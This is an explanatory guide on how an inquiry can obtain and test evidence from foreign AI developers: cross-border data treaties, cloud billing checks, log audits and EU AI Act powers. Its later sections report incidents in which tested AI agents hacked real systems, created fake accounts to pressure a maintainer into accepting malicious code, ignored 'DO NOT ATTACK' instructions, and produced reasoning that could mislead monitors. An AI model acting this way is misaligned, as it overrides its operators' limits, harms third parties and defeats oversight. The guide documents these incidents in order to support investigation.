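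British authorities had sent 20,142 orders by October 2024, many of them for live interception, according to Salgado. The Home Office called the effect "transformative". Such an order would almost certainly be the quickest way for the police in Leeds to get the attacker's chats, if the developer counts as a provider under the agreement.

Under the agreements, an order must concern a serious crime, identify a specific account or something similar, and be open to independent review. Authorities cannot use an agreement to collect data in bulk, target Americans or people in the United States, or make a company decrypt data. The agreements also restrict how long authorities can keep the data and with whom they can share them, which affects whether an inquiry can obtain a copy.

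The British agreement covers data that a company holds for its users as a service provider, so it would be a poor way to get the company's own employees' emails about whether to call the police. The police would need mutual legal assistance to get those emails.

Canada has been negotiating an agreement with the United States since 2022. Juno News' *Can U.S. authorities access your data without a Canadian judge?* reported in October 2026 that the talks were continuing. Salgado argues that Canada is endangering the talks with Bill C-22, which would let the government require online services, including foreign ones, to build in ways for the authorities to obtain data. Senior members of the US Congress warned Canada in May that the bill could prevent an agreement. They had already reacted angrily to reports that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to make encrypted files readable.

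The bill is close to becoming law. The Canadian Senate passed it by 58 votes to 6 on 3 December and sent it back to the House of Commons with amendments. Before that vote, senators rejected a proposal that would have stopped the government from using part of the bill to make companies weaken encryption, as *I Obviously Believe It Can* (Geist, 2026) describes. That rejection does not necessarily end Canada's chances of an agreement, since the American government decides whether Canada's laws qualify and Congress can object. For now, Canadian police who want chats from California have to use mutual legal assistance.

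### The EU's new orders and two treaties

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has applied in every member state except Denmark since 18 August 2026. It lets authorities in one member state order a company that offers services in the EU to preserve or produce data, wherever the company stores it. Companies must name an office or representative in the EU to receive these orders, and normally have 10 days to produce the data, or 8 hours in an emergency. Prosecutors can order the production of subscriber details, but orders for content need a judge's approval and are generally limited to crimes punishable by at least three years in prison.

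The Regulation covers services for which storing users' data is a defining feature, which arguably includes a chatbot that saves conversations. British police cannot use it because Britain has left the EU. If the man in Leeds had also plotted with somebody in Sweden, a Swedish judge could issue an order in a Swedish investigation. An American developer could object that the Stored Communications Act forbids it to hand over the chats, and the Regulation sets out how a court considers such conflicts.

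The Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention would help a wider group of countries. It would let authorities in one country ask a company in another directly for subscriber details. They could also send an order for subscriber details or traffic data to the other country's government, which would then make the company comply. The protocol has faster procedures for emergencies. It takes effect only after five countries have ratified it, and binds only those that have. Serbia and Japan ratified it in 2023, but most of the countries that signed had not done so by the end of 2025, so an investigator should check the current list of ratifications before relying on the protocol.

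Bill C-22 would give Canada similar procedures. Geist explains that Canadian courts could authorise police to request subscriber information and transmission data directly from foreign platforms, and worries that this would weaken privacy safeguards. According to the Parliament of Canada, the bill would also allow arrangements for enforcing foreign decisions against people in Canada who hold such data. Neither procedure would cover what a user typed to a chatbot.

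The UN cybercrime convention is broader, but at the end of 2025 it had not taken effect and was far short of the 40 ratifications it needs. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and countries began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. It would require members to help each other collect electronic evidence of any crime punishable by at least four years in prison, even if the crime did not involve computers. The United States did not sign in Hanoi, so the convention would not currently help anyone get records from a Californian company.

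### The OVHcloud case

Police sometimes skip these procedures and use their own country's courts against a foreign company. This can cause serious problems, as in the dispute between Canada and OVHcloud, a French cloud host.

In April 2024 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police obtained a production order for account data linked to four internet addresses in a national security investigation. The servers were in France, Britain and Australia. The order named a French company and its Canadian subsidiary, and it covered subscriber details and similar records but not messages. According to heise online's *Canadian Court*, the subsidiary had no technical access to the parent company's data in Europe.

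The French company said it did not operate in Canada and that a French law barred it from giving such data to foreign authorities outside official channels. Techzine's *Canadian court may threaten European sovereignty* puts the penalties at up to €90,000 and six months in prison. France offered to deal quickly with a request under its mutual legal assistance treaty with Canada.

Judge Heather Perkins-McVey upheld the order on 25 September 2025. Following the 2018 Craigslist decision, she held that the parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada. OVHcloud ran data centres there, and its website presented the group as a single global business. She also found that the subsidiary had enough control over the data, partly because it had helped police with a German address in an earlier case. She held that the French law applied, but that France rarely enforced it and there was no real risk of prosecution.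 In her view, the police could choose between the treaty and a production order.

*What digital sovereignty?* disputes nearly every step of this reasoning. It argues that the Craigslist case was different because Craigslist had told the police it would comply if they obtained an order. It also argues that a subsidiary does not control its parent, and that passing a request to a parent willing to help does not prove such control. Courts should also respect a foreign law even if prosecutors seldom use it, it says, since Canada would strongly object if a French judge told a Toronto company to break Canadian law.

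The criticism about control is persuasive. If a company's past help counts as proof that it controls the data, its lawyers will tell it to stop helping. That would also hurt inquiries, which depend heavily on subsidiaries being willing to ask head office for files.

The order still had not produced the data by July 2026, more than two years after it was issued. That month, OVHcloud (2026) confirmed that Canadian authorities had charged both companies with failing to comply and with obstruction of justice. It said it would fight the charges and that France could still process a treaty request within weeks. The police may have had reasons for avoiding the treaty that they could not make public, but on the known facts they would have done better to send France a request in 2024, at the same time as the order.

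### When an inquiry may receive what the police have obtained

Most of the fast routes exist because governments agreed to help each other prosecute crimes. Investigators usually have to identify a serious offence and satisfy a judge before a developer has to reveal someone's private conversations. An inquiry into why an attack happened may have no suspect and no charge. Governments could write a treaty that covers such inquiries and gives users similar protection, but none of the agreements described here does that.

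An inquiry also cannot just ask the police to collect evidence for it, because the police need a criminal investigation of their own. If the attacker is dead and nobody else is under suspicion, the police may have no grounds to request help from another country. The chats held by the developer could then become harder to get just as public pressure for an inquiry grows.

If the police already have the chats, the inquiry can ask for them under rule 9 or demand them under section 21 without a dispute over jurisdiction. But the country that supplied the evidence may have restricted its use. Under Britain's Crime (International Co-operation) Act 2003, the police can use evidence obtained through mutual legal assistance only for the purpose stated in the request, unless the foreign authority consents to another use. If the police give the chats to an inquiry without that consent, they may break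 British law and damage relations with the Department of Justice.

The inquiry should therefore ask the police at the start which route they used, what purpose they stated, and whether they will seek consent for the inquiry to see the material. If they have not yet sent their request, they can mention the inquiry in it and ask for consent in advance. If they obtained data under the CLOUD Act agreement, they need to check its separate limits on sharing. A section 21 notice does not remove these restrictions, because a person can refuse to give an inquiry anything that a civil court could not make them produce.

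A criminal trial may solve the problem, because the treaty between Britain and the United States generally allows any use of evidence that has properly become public in a trial. If prosecutors read the attacker's chats to the jury, the inquiry can use them. But the inquiry may have to wait a year or more for the trial, and prosecutors will present only the messages that help prove their case, so messages showing that the chatbot tried to discourage the attacker might never come out in court.

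### Three requests to California

Suppose the inquiry into the Leeds attack needs the man's chat logs, the developer's internal emails about him, and testimony from an engineer who worked on the system that flags dangerous chats. The developer is in San Francisco and has declined to help, and no single route is likely to produce all three.

The inquiry should ask the police for the chat logs. If the man is awaiting trial, the police can send the developer an order under the CLOUD Act agreement, and the inquiry can ask them for a copy on the terms described above. The inquiry should also ask the man for his consent. He may be able to download the conversations himself or sign a form that allows the developer to release them, although his lawyer may advise him not to consent before the trial. In Australia, the police could use Australia's own agreement. In Canada, they would need mutual legal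 assistance, and the inquiry should allow at least six months for the logs when it plans its hearings.

The internal emails need a different approach because they belong to the company, not a user. The Stored Communications Act does not normally stop a company from disclosing its own staff's emails, so the developer can hand them over if it wants to. The inquiry should first serve a notice on the London subsidiary for any copies it controls, and offer to let the parent black out the man's messages. If that fails, the victims could request the emails under section 1782 for use in a lawsuit against somebody else, or sue the developer in California and demand them as part of that case. They should ask the judge early for permission to share the emails with the inquiry, since the developer will probably seek an order restricting their use.

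The police could request the emails through mutual legal assistance, but only if the emails might be evidence of a crime. That would be easy to show if the police suspected the developer of an offence. If the attacker were the only suspect, an American judge might doubt that a discussion among staff in San Francisco could prove anything about him.

The engineer is the easiest to approach but the hardest to compel. American law allows her to testify voluntarily to a foreign investigation, and she can do so by video from home without a court order. The inquiry should write to her personally, offer to pay for a lawyer if it can, and ask whether the company's confidentiality rules worry her. If she refuses, the HN86 ruling supports sending her a notice, but only an American court could make her testify. She is a short drive from the courthouse in the Manitoba commission's case, and the decision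 against that commission would also count against the inquiry. The victims could apply under section 1782 to question her for their own lawsuit, and the transcript might then reach the inquiry.

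## Checking a developer's account against cloud and compute records

The developer's staff will have selected most of the records that reach an inquiry. They decide which systems to search and what counts as a match, and even an honest search can miss a database. An inquiry can check what they produce against records that someone else made for a different purpose. The cloud host is often the best source of these, because it has to measure its customers' usage to bill them.

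### What a cloud host can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) found, from conversations with hosts and from their privacy policies, that hosts already collect a lot of data on their customers for billing, maintenance, fraud detection and legal compliance. A host can collect most of this data without opening a customer's files.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
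|---|---|---|
| Account and payment details | Who rented the computers and who paid | Whether the customer was acting for somebody else |
| Bills | How many chips the customer rented, of what kind and for how long | What the chips were doing |
| Job times | When each task started, stopped or crashed | Which model the task involved |
| Hardware readings | How hard the chips were working | Whether the work was useful |
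| Network traffic | When data moved, how much and where to | What the data contained |
| Power use | Whether the machines were busy or idle | Which customer was using them, if several shared a meter |

The host's records may not show when jobs ran, because a developer that rents whole machines often runs its own scheduling software on them. The host then knows only when the machines were on and how busy they were.

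Heim and colleagues think hosts can probably use such data to distinguish large-scale training from inference, which means running a finished model for users. Training keeps thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks, whereas inference tends to rise and fall with users' waking hours. Hosts can also estimate how much computation a job used. But they cannot tell what data a developer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without seeing its code or data.

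In the Leeds example, the host might be able to show that the developer's stored data shrank sharply the day after the attack. That would give the inquiry a good reason to ask what the developer had deleted.

A computer ordinarily has to decrypt data in its memory to work on it, so a host that controls the machine might be able to read the data then, even without the keys. Confidential computing largely prevents this by using the chip to keep the memory unreadable to the host's staff. The host can still see the bill, the number of chips used, how long they ran and how much electricity they used.

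Confidential computing could also help investigators, because the hardware can sign a statement identifying the software it ran. Heim and colleagues suggest that developers might eventually use this to prove facts about a training run without revealing the data. The developer has to set this up before the run, so investigators are unlikely to find such proof for an old model.

### Whom to serve

Suppose the host in the Leeds example is an American company whose Irish subsidiary signs European contracts and whose Swedish subsidiary runs the building. The Irish company probably has the contract and the bills, while the Swedish one has the power readings and the door logs. The American parent may be able to see all of these records.

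The inquiry should start with the developer, which can normally download its own bills and usage records and therefore controls them. It should ask the developer to authorise the host to send the originals directly, so that the inquiry doesn't have to rely on the developer's copies. A developer that is confident in its figures loses little by agreeing, and its consent leaves the host little reason to worry about customer confidentiality.

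If the developer refuses, the inquiry can serve a notice on the host's British company, provided that company has a right to the records. The OVHcloud dispute suggests that a local subsidiary may not be able to get its parent's data. A British notice to the Irish, Swedish or American company would face the same objections as one to a foreign developer. In a criminal case, the police could use mutual legal assistance with Ireland or Sweden, or ask the American authorities for a warrant for the parent's data.

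Many cloud providers promise to tell a customer when someone demands the customer's records. Investigators who fear deletion should therefore have both the provider and the developer preserve their records before requesting any. They should also ask who owns the data center and who supplies its electricity, since the company that bills the developer may be renting the machines from another company.

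### Rules for large users of computing

Investigators cannot count on a government register of who rents this much computing. When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, the United States was preparing to make hosts identify foreign customers and report those that trained very capable models. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind much of that plan, and the Commerce Department does not appear to have finalised its proposed customer-identification rule. American hosts still screen customers for other reasons, such as complying with sanctions. Britain appears to have no general register either.

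The EU's AI Act puts the main duty on developers. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once the training of a general-purpose model passes 10^25 operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication), or once it knows that it will. The developer must also document the computation, the training time and the known or estimated energy use. Investigators can compare these three figures with the host's.

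A separate EU directive requires the operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, their data traffic and the amount of data they store. Each report covers a whole data centre, so it would help only if the developer rented most of the building.

### Working out the computation

Suppose the developer of the Leeds chatbot says that training its model took 0.9 × 10^25 operations, just under the EU threshold. The host's bills show that it rented 10,000 chips for 90 days. The inquiry can estimate the most that those chips would realistically have done:

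> computation = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds

The peak speed, here 10^15 operations a second, comes from the chip maker's data sheet. Chips in a large training run never reach their peak because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other, so the calculation uses an assumed 40% of the peak. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds.

> 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25

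That is more than three times what the developer declared. At the same rate, the declared amount would have taken about 26 days, which leaves 64 days to explain.

The 40% is an assumption, so the inquiry should test other values. At 30% the total is 2.3 × 10^25, and at 50% it is 3.9 × 10^25. For the declared figure to account for all 90 days, the chips would have had to run at less than 12% of their peak, which would be very poor for such an expensive job. The inquiry should also check the peak speed by having the developer say which number format it used, since many chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

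The Act presumes that a model above the EU threshold poses systemic risk, and its developer must then assess and reduce that risk. The July 2026 amendment appears to have kept the threshold at 10^25, though the Commission can change it. Even the lowest of the three estimates is more than double that figure, so investigators can leave the exact share of peak speed unsettled, but they need to find out what else the chips were doing.

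If the records show more compute than the developer reported, there may be an innocent explanation. Training runs crash, and the developer may have thrown away weeks of work after finding a mistake in the data. It may have used the chips for small experiments, trained a different model or served users. A contract may also have required it to pay for chips that sat idle. The developer could also have left out fine-tuning and the making of artificial training data because it didn't realise that the AI Act counts them towards the total.

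Each explanation should have left evidence. A crashed run leaves error logs and usually some checkpoints, which are copies of the model that the developer saves during training. Serving users produces outside traffic that follows a daily pattern. Idle chips use much less electricity. If each chip and its share of the cooling draws 1.4 kilowatts when busy, 10,000 chips use about 30,000 megawatt-hours if they are busy for 90 days, but only about 8,700 if they are busy for 26. Idle machines still draw some power, so the real difference would be smaller.

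The inquiry can also estimate the training compute from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Training many language models takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need about 0.9 × 10^25 operations, which matches the developer's figure. The inquiry can check the number of parameters against the size of the saved model. The remaining dispute would be about how much data the developer used, which its data-loading logs should help to settle.

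A developer can split its work among several hosts, so one host's bills don't put an upper limit on the compute it used. Heim and colleagues want hosts to report in a standard form partly for this reason. Some developers also own their data centres or have close ties to their host, which makes the host's records less independent evidence. Investigators might then turn to the electricity supplier or the company that sold the chips.

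### Testing the records that a developer produces

As soon as a file arrives, the inquiry should calculate its hash, or digital fingerprint, keep an untouched copy, and start a log of everyone who handles it, known as the chain of custody. This hash cannot reveal changes made before the file arrived, so the inquiry should ask whether the developer calculated its own hashes and when.

Some records change in normal use, such as an agent's memory or the collection of documents a chatbot searches. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend taking a dated snapshot of these. A snapshot from June may not match what the system used in March, so the inquiry should label it as showing the June version.

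Many logs number their entries. If the reviewers' log jumps from 4,017 to 4,022, the inquiry should ask why four numbers are missing. Software sometimes reserves numbers that it never uses, or divides them among several machines, so a gap alone doesn't prove that entries were deleted. The reply should come from an engineer who can show the same pattern in unrelated parts of the log.

Random samples help when there are too many records to check one by one. If 1% of a large set of records are wrong, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. To find missing chats, an inquiry has to start from another list, such as the messages on the man's phone or the alerts a moderation contractor received, and check whether the developer produced the matching entries, because a sample of the chats it was given cannot include the missing ones.

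A copy held by someone else is the best test of whether the developer's log is complete, but comparing the two takes care. Their timestamps may differ by a few seconds or use different time zones, and the man may have deleted messages from his phone. If the phone contains a message that is missing from the developer's log, the developer needs to explain why.

The inquiry should also ask what the developer searched, as well as what it found, because a search can miss records even when nobody is hiding anything. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, it discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment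 of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

### Fujitsu and the Horizon records

Fujitsu built and ran Horizon, the accounting system whose records the Post Office used to prosecute hundreds of sub-postmasters over money that was often not missing. Fujitsu also kept the archive of transactions, and in many prosecutions its staff testified that they had checked the archive's digital fingerprints and looked for missing message numbers.

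Those checks could show that nobody had altered the archive, but not that Horizon had recorded the transactions correctly, which was what the sub-postmasters disputed. An AI developer's safety log could have the same weakness, since a matching hash does not show whether the safety filter was working.

The evidence of faults was in other records, especially Fujitsu's Known Error Log and support tickets. When sub-postmasters sued the Post Office, their expert asked for the error log. The Post Office called it a red herring and said Fujitsu controlled it, but the experts on both sides eventually used it. The Post Office also told the court that earlier versions of the log's entries no longer existed. In autumn 2019, after the trial had ended, it emerged that Fujitsu had kept them, and the Post Office disclosed thousands.

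The public inquiry that followed could compel documents, but Fujitsu's disclosure was still late and incomplete. Some documents arrived so soon before Fujitsu's engineers testified that lawyers had little time to prepare. The hearings helped to expose what was missing, because counsel could question one organisation's witnesses about the other's emails and the records mentioned in them. In January 2024 Paul Patterson, the head of Fujitsu's European business, accepted that the company had known of bugs early on and that witness statements used in prosecutions had left them out.

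An inquiry into a chatbot could look for gaps this way before hearings start. It should list every ticket number, file name and meeting mentioned in the developer's emails, then check whether the developer has produced the corresponding records. It should also ask for the bug tracker's edit history, since the current version may omit what staff wrote at the time.

### Replaying an event

Investigators can also give the same conversation to the same version of the model and compare its response with the log. The two may differ even if the log is accurate, because most chatbots choose each word partly at random. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list other things that can change the result, including the settings, the documents the system retrieved, the state of its tools and how the developer routes requests between models.

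Investigators therefore have to run a replay many times to estimate how often the model gives the dangerous answer. If it appears in 40 of 100 runs, the logged answer is plausible. If it appears in none of 25, the true rate could still be as high as about 11%, so the replay would not prove that somebody forged the log.

The most useful recent example comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Staff traced the traffic to AI agents they were testing. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI found no real-world harm.

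The logs recorded these actions and the model's written reasoning, which called the people it was targeting "personas". The logs could not show whether the model attacked because it thought those people were part of the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the institute still did not know how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test.

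In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the point just before the model submitted the code. They replaced the history with a summary of the model's work so far, as the original test software did when a task ran long, and added evidence to the summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In some runs, the model carried on with the task while another program imitated the internet, so that nothing reached the real one. In others, the researchers asked the model directly whether an attack would do harm.

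After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the test's scope. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every run, even after 16 edits. When a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" was also added, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere between about 3% and 31%.

The replay weakened the easiest explanation for the incident, that the model lacked the information to know its targets were real. Investigators who had only the original log might have accepted that explanation, because the model's reasoning supported it. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that the reasoning was often poor. For example, the model treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too.

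Anthropic had already learned not to rely on Claude's written reasoning. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that the company's July account of its cyber incidents relied on what Claude had written about its beliefs. Anthropic revised that account in September after rerunning parts of the transcripts and examining activity inside the model.

The summary and the imitation internet in the AISI replay only approximated the original test, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a simulation. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. All the experiments concerned hacking tests, so they may be weak evidence of how a chatbot talks to a man planning an attack.

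*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic's separate study of the same incident, counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the institute's 43 runs with Mythos 5. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, in replays from one point in the transcript, the model began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The institute's replays used edited summaries, so the two sets of rates are not directly comparable, but both suggest that Mythos 5 is unusually likely to attack.

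The two organisations disagree about whether newer models did better because their training had improved or because they were more aware of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues think this awareness may explain part of the improvement in Claude Opus 5.5. An inquiry should take that possibility seriously if a developer offers a clean replay on its latest model as proof that it has fixed a problem.

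Neither investigation was fully independent. AISI had run the test that went wrong, Anthropic had built the model, and the two shared their findings as they worked. They agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the complete transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted copies. AISI is also giving METR the transcripts for a separate review. An inquiry could offer a developer similar terms and include its own expert among the few people who read the unredacted records.

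Replays can test a company's safety systems as well as its model. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports Anthropic's statement that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. But Järviniemi and colleagues note that in one of Anthropic's own earlier incidents, a monitor that checks transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the problem, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. In the Leeds case, the inquiry could have the developer run the man's chats through the safety filter it used in March 2026, with an outside expert watching. If the filter raised flags that were missing from the records, the inquiry would know which records to ask for next.

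## Using what regulators, attorneys general and legislatures can demand

An inquiry into the Leeds attack could threaten the developer with a £1,000 fine or, with the High Court's help, contempt proceedings. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a developer 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be €600 million for a company with sales of €20 billion. It can also order the developer to take a model off the EU market. A company that wants to keep selling in a regulator's territory, and will deal with the same officials next year, has a good reason to answer them that it lacks with a temporary inquiry.

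Losing customers can make a company act faster than a fine can. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its most capable models. According to Perez, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The company disputed the government's reasons but trained a new filter against the weakness officials had pointed to, and both models were available again by 1 July. After that, a developer would be unlikely to ignore a letter from the department, although in this case the department was not seeking records.

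However, a regulator can ask only about matters covered by the laws it enforces, and legislators rarely wrote those laws to deal with a single death.

### Requests for documents under the EU AI Act

The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These models can do many different tasks, and most chatbots run on one.

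*Article 91*, as currently published on the European Commission's website, lets the Commission ask a developer for the documentation that the Act makes it keep, and for anything else the Commission needs to judge whether the developer complies. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may reply for the developer, but the developer remains responsible for any mistakes. Most developers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, who can be made to answer. The Commission therefore has little need to argue about whether its power covers a foreign company, as the Serious Fraud Office did with KBR.

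The scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, can prompt a request. National authorities that police AI products can also ask the Commission to use its powers when they need help with their own work under the Act, according to the text on SpringLex. A Swedish authority could do this if the Leeds chatbot caused harm in Sweden, but a British inquiry could not.

Article 91 covers documents and information, but not interviews. The law firm Orrick (2024) noted that the original Act gave the Commission no direct power to question staff or inspect offices. The July 2026 amendment partly filled that gap with a new Article 75a. According to Mondaq, it lets the AI Office interview people and inspect premises when it investigates certain AI systems, including those built by the developer of the underlying model. A chatbot run by the company that trained its model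 would qualify. The AI Office could then ask to interview the people who reviewed a user's chats, but only while investigating a breach of the Act. It could not send inspectors to San Francisco without American consent.

### Testing the model itself

Under Article 92 the Commission can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do it, usually because the developer's documents have not settled whether it complies. The article mentions access to source code and through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, adds that evaluators may get the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. They may also get every level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

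EU law lets the Commission demand access to a model as well as documents about it, whereas Britain's Inquiries Act 2005 leaves unclear whether investigators can do so. The Commission must specify the access it wants in a formal decision, with a deadline, and it can set a minimum connection speed. Evaluators may need to run a test thousands of times, which a slow connection could make impractical.

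The Commission can also require the developer to stop logging the evaluators' activity where this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise the developer could see which weaknesses the evaluators were looking for and prepare its answers, or even retrain the model. An inquiry that negotiates supervised testing on a developer's premises should ask for the same protection.

Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. It must also check the expert's security arrangements. The developer can object that an expert is not independent. These rules may exclude some of the best-qualified people, because many outside specialists in testing advanced models have worked under contract for the companies that make them.

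etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was building secure test environments of its own so that it would not have to rely on developers' statements. It does not appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92 yet. Once it has carried one out, other investigators will benefit indirectly, since a developer that has given EU evaluators the same access as its staff can hardly tell a British inquiry that such access is technically impossible.

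### From preliminary findings to a fine

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can be fined for breaking the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and also for ignoring a request for information, answering it misleadingly or obstructing an evaluation. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. Each request for information restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten.

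The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The reply may not exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence. The developer can see the Commission's file only at this stage. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with other people's business secrets blacked out. Outside lawyers and experts the developer has named in advance can read nearly all the evidence in full, but they may not show it to the developer.

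An inquiry could adapt this arrangement for its own core participants. For example, the victims' technical expert could read how the developer's safety filter worked without the victims or the press seeing the details.

The rules on confidentiality claims are also worth copying. The Commission can require a company to justify each claim, supply a redacted copy and briefly describe each redacted passage. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. These descriptions would have been useful in the dispute over Boris Johnson's WhatsApp messages.

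### The requests of August and November 2026

Until August 2026 the AI Office relied on informal talks with developers, which the European Commission still describes as its first choice for checking compliance. The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. The Commission does not appear to have published the date. Mondaq gives 29 August, which must be wrong because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) quoted.

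The requests fell into two groups, one on safety and one on copyright. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, mainly because they had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries. A Commission spokesman said the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The Commission has not named them or said how many received the safety questions.

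Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. The amended AI Act takes the same approach to AI systems that the AI Office supervises, so an incomplete answer risks a fine only if the request was made by formal decision. There is no such distinction for models. Under Article 91, the developer "shall supply the information requested", so these recipients had to answer despite the title. Euractiv adds that the Commission can follow an unanswered request with a second one and then a fine. A developer that ignored the first letter would therefore be breaking the law, but would probably get another chance to answer before being fined.

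OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their summer hacking incidents before the public knew, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The incidents led the AI Office to send both companies more questions on Friday 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports Virkkunen's explanation that the Commission had received incident reports but still lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. In August, Anthropic found transcripts that its July search had missed, which suggests she was right.

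The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Investigators would most want to reuse the question about the number of incidents, because they can ask it without already knowing about a specific incident.

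The companies may argue that the Act does not cover these incidents, because it excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market and all the incidents began in tests. A Commission official replied, in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, that the Act will not apply during testing but does apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. That reading is plausible for a model already on sale, because its developer has a continuing duty to assess its risks, but harder to defend for a model that nobody outside the company can use. If a court sided with the developers, the AI Office would have no clear right to records of some of the most serious incidents.

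A court may have to decide soon. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

### Attorneys general and Congress

In June 2026 a group of American states investigating OpenAI served it with a joint subpoena, and two months later Alabama sent its own over the Hugging Face attack. State consumer-protection laws generally let an attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, demand documents and testimony before deciding whether to sue. The company can ask a judge to narrow the demand, and the attorney general needs a judge to enforce it. States that investigate together usually share documents and negotiate as a group, so a state with few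 lawyers can take on a very large company.

These investigations often end in a settlement, and the evidence may then stay secret. The states can prevent that by negotiating for disclosure as a term of the settlement. The tobacco settlements of 1998 required cigarette makers to make millions of internal documents public, and researchers still use them. A foreign inquiry that knows of a multistate investigation could write to the attorneys general early and ask them to seek a similar term, or at least permission to share relevant documents with the inquiry.

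The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers and competition, has a power closer to that of an inquiry because it can order companies to answer questions for a general study without suspecting any of them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, about chatbots that act as companions. The FTC can share some evidence with foreign agencies, but mainly to help them investigate breaches of their own laws against deceptive or similar commercial practices, so few inquiries would qualify.

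Congressional committees can also compel evidence, though they usually start by asking. On 8 May 2026 James Comer, chair of the House Oversight Committee (2026), wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about possible conflicts of interest in the company's investments. Comer asked the company to provide, within two weeks, a briefing from a senior legal officer and all documents since 2015 about its conflict-of-interest policies and the audit committee that reviews such conflicts.

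The letter cited the committee's authority to investigate "any matter" at "any time", but it was not a subpoena, so OpenAI could have missed the deadline without breaking the law. Like a British rule 9 request, it gave the company a chance to cooperate voluntarily. If a company refuses such a request, the chair can issue a subpoena and show that he asked for cooperation first. Lawyers advising an inquiry should therefore check whether a company that "provided documents to Congress" did so under a subpoena or chose what to send.

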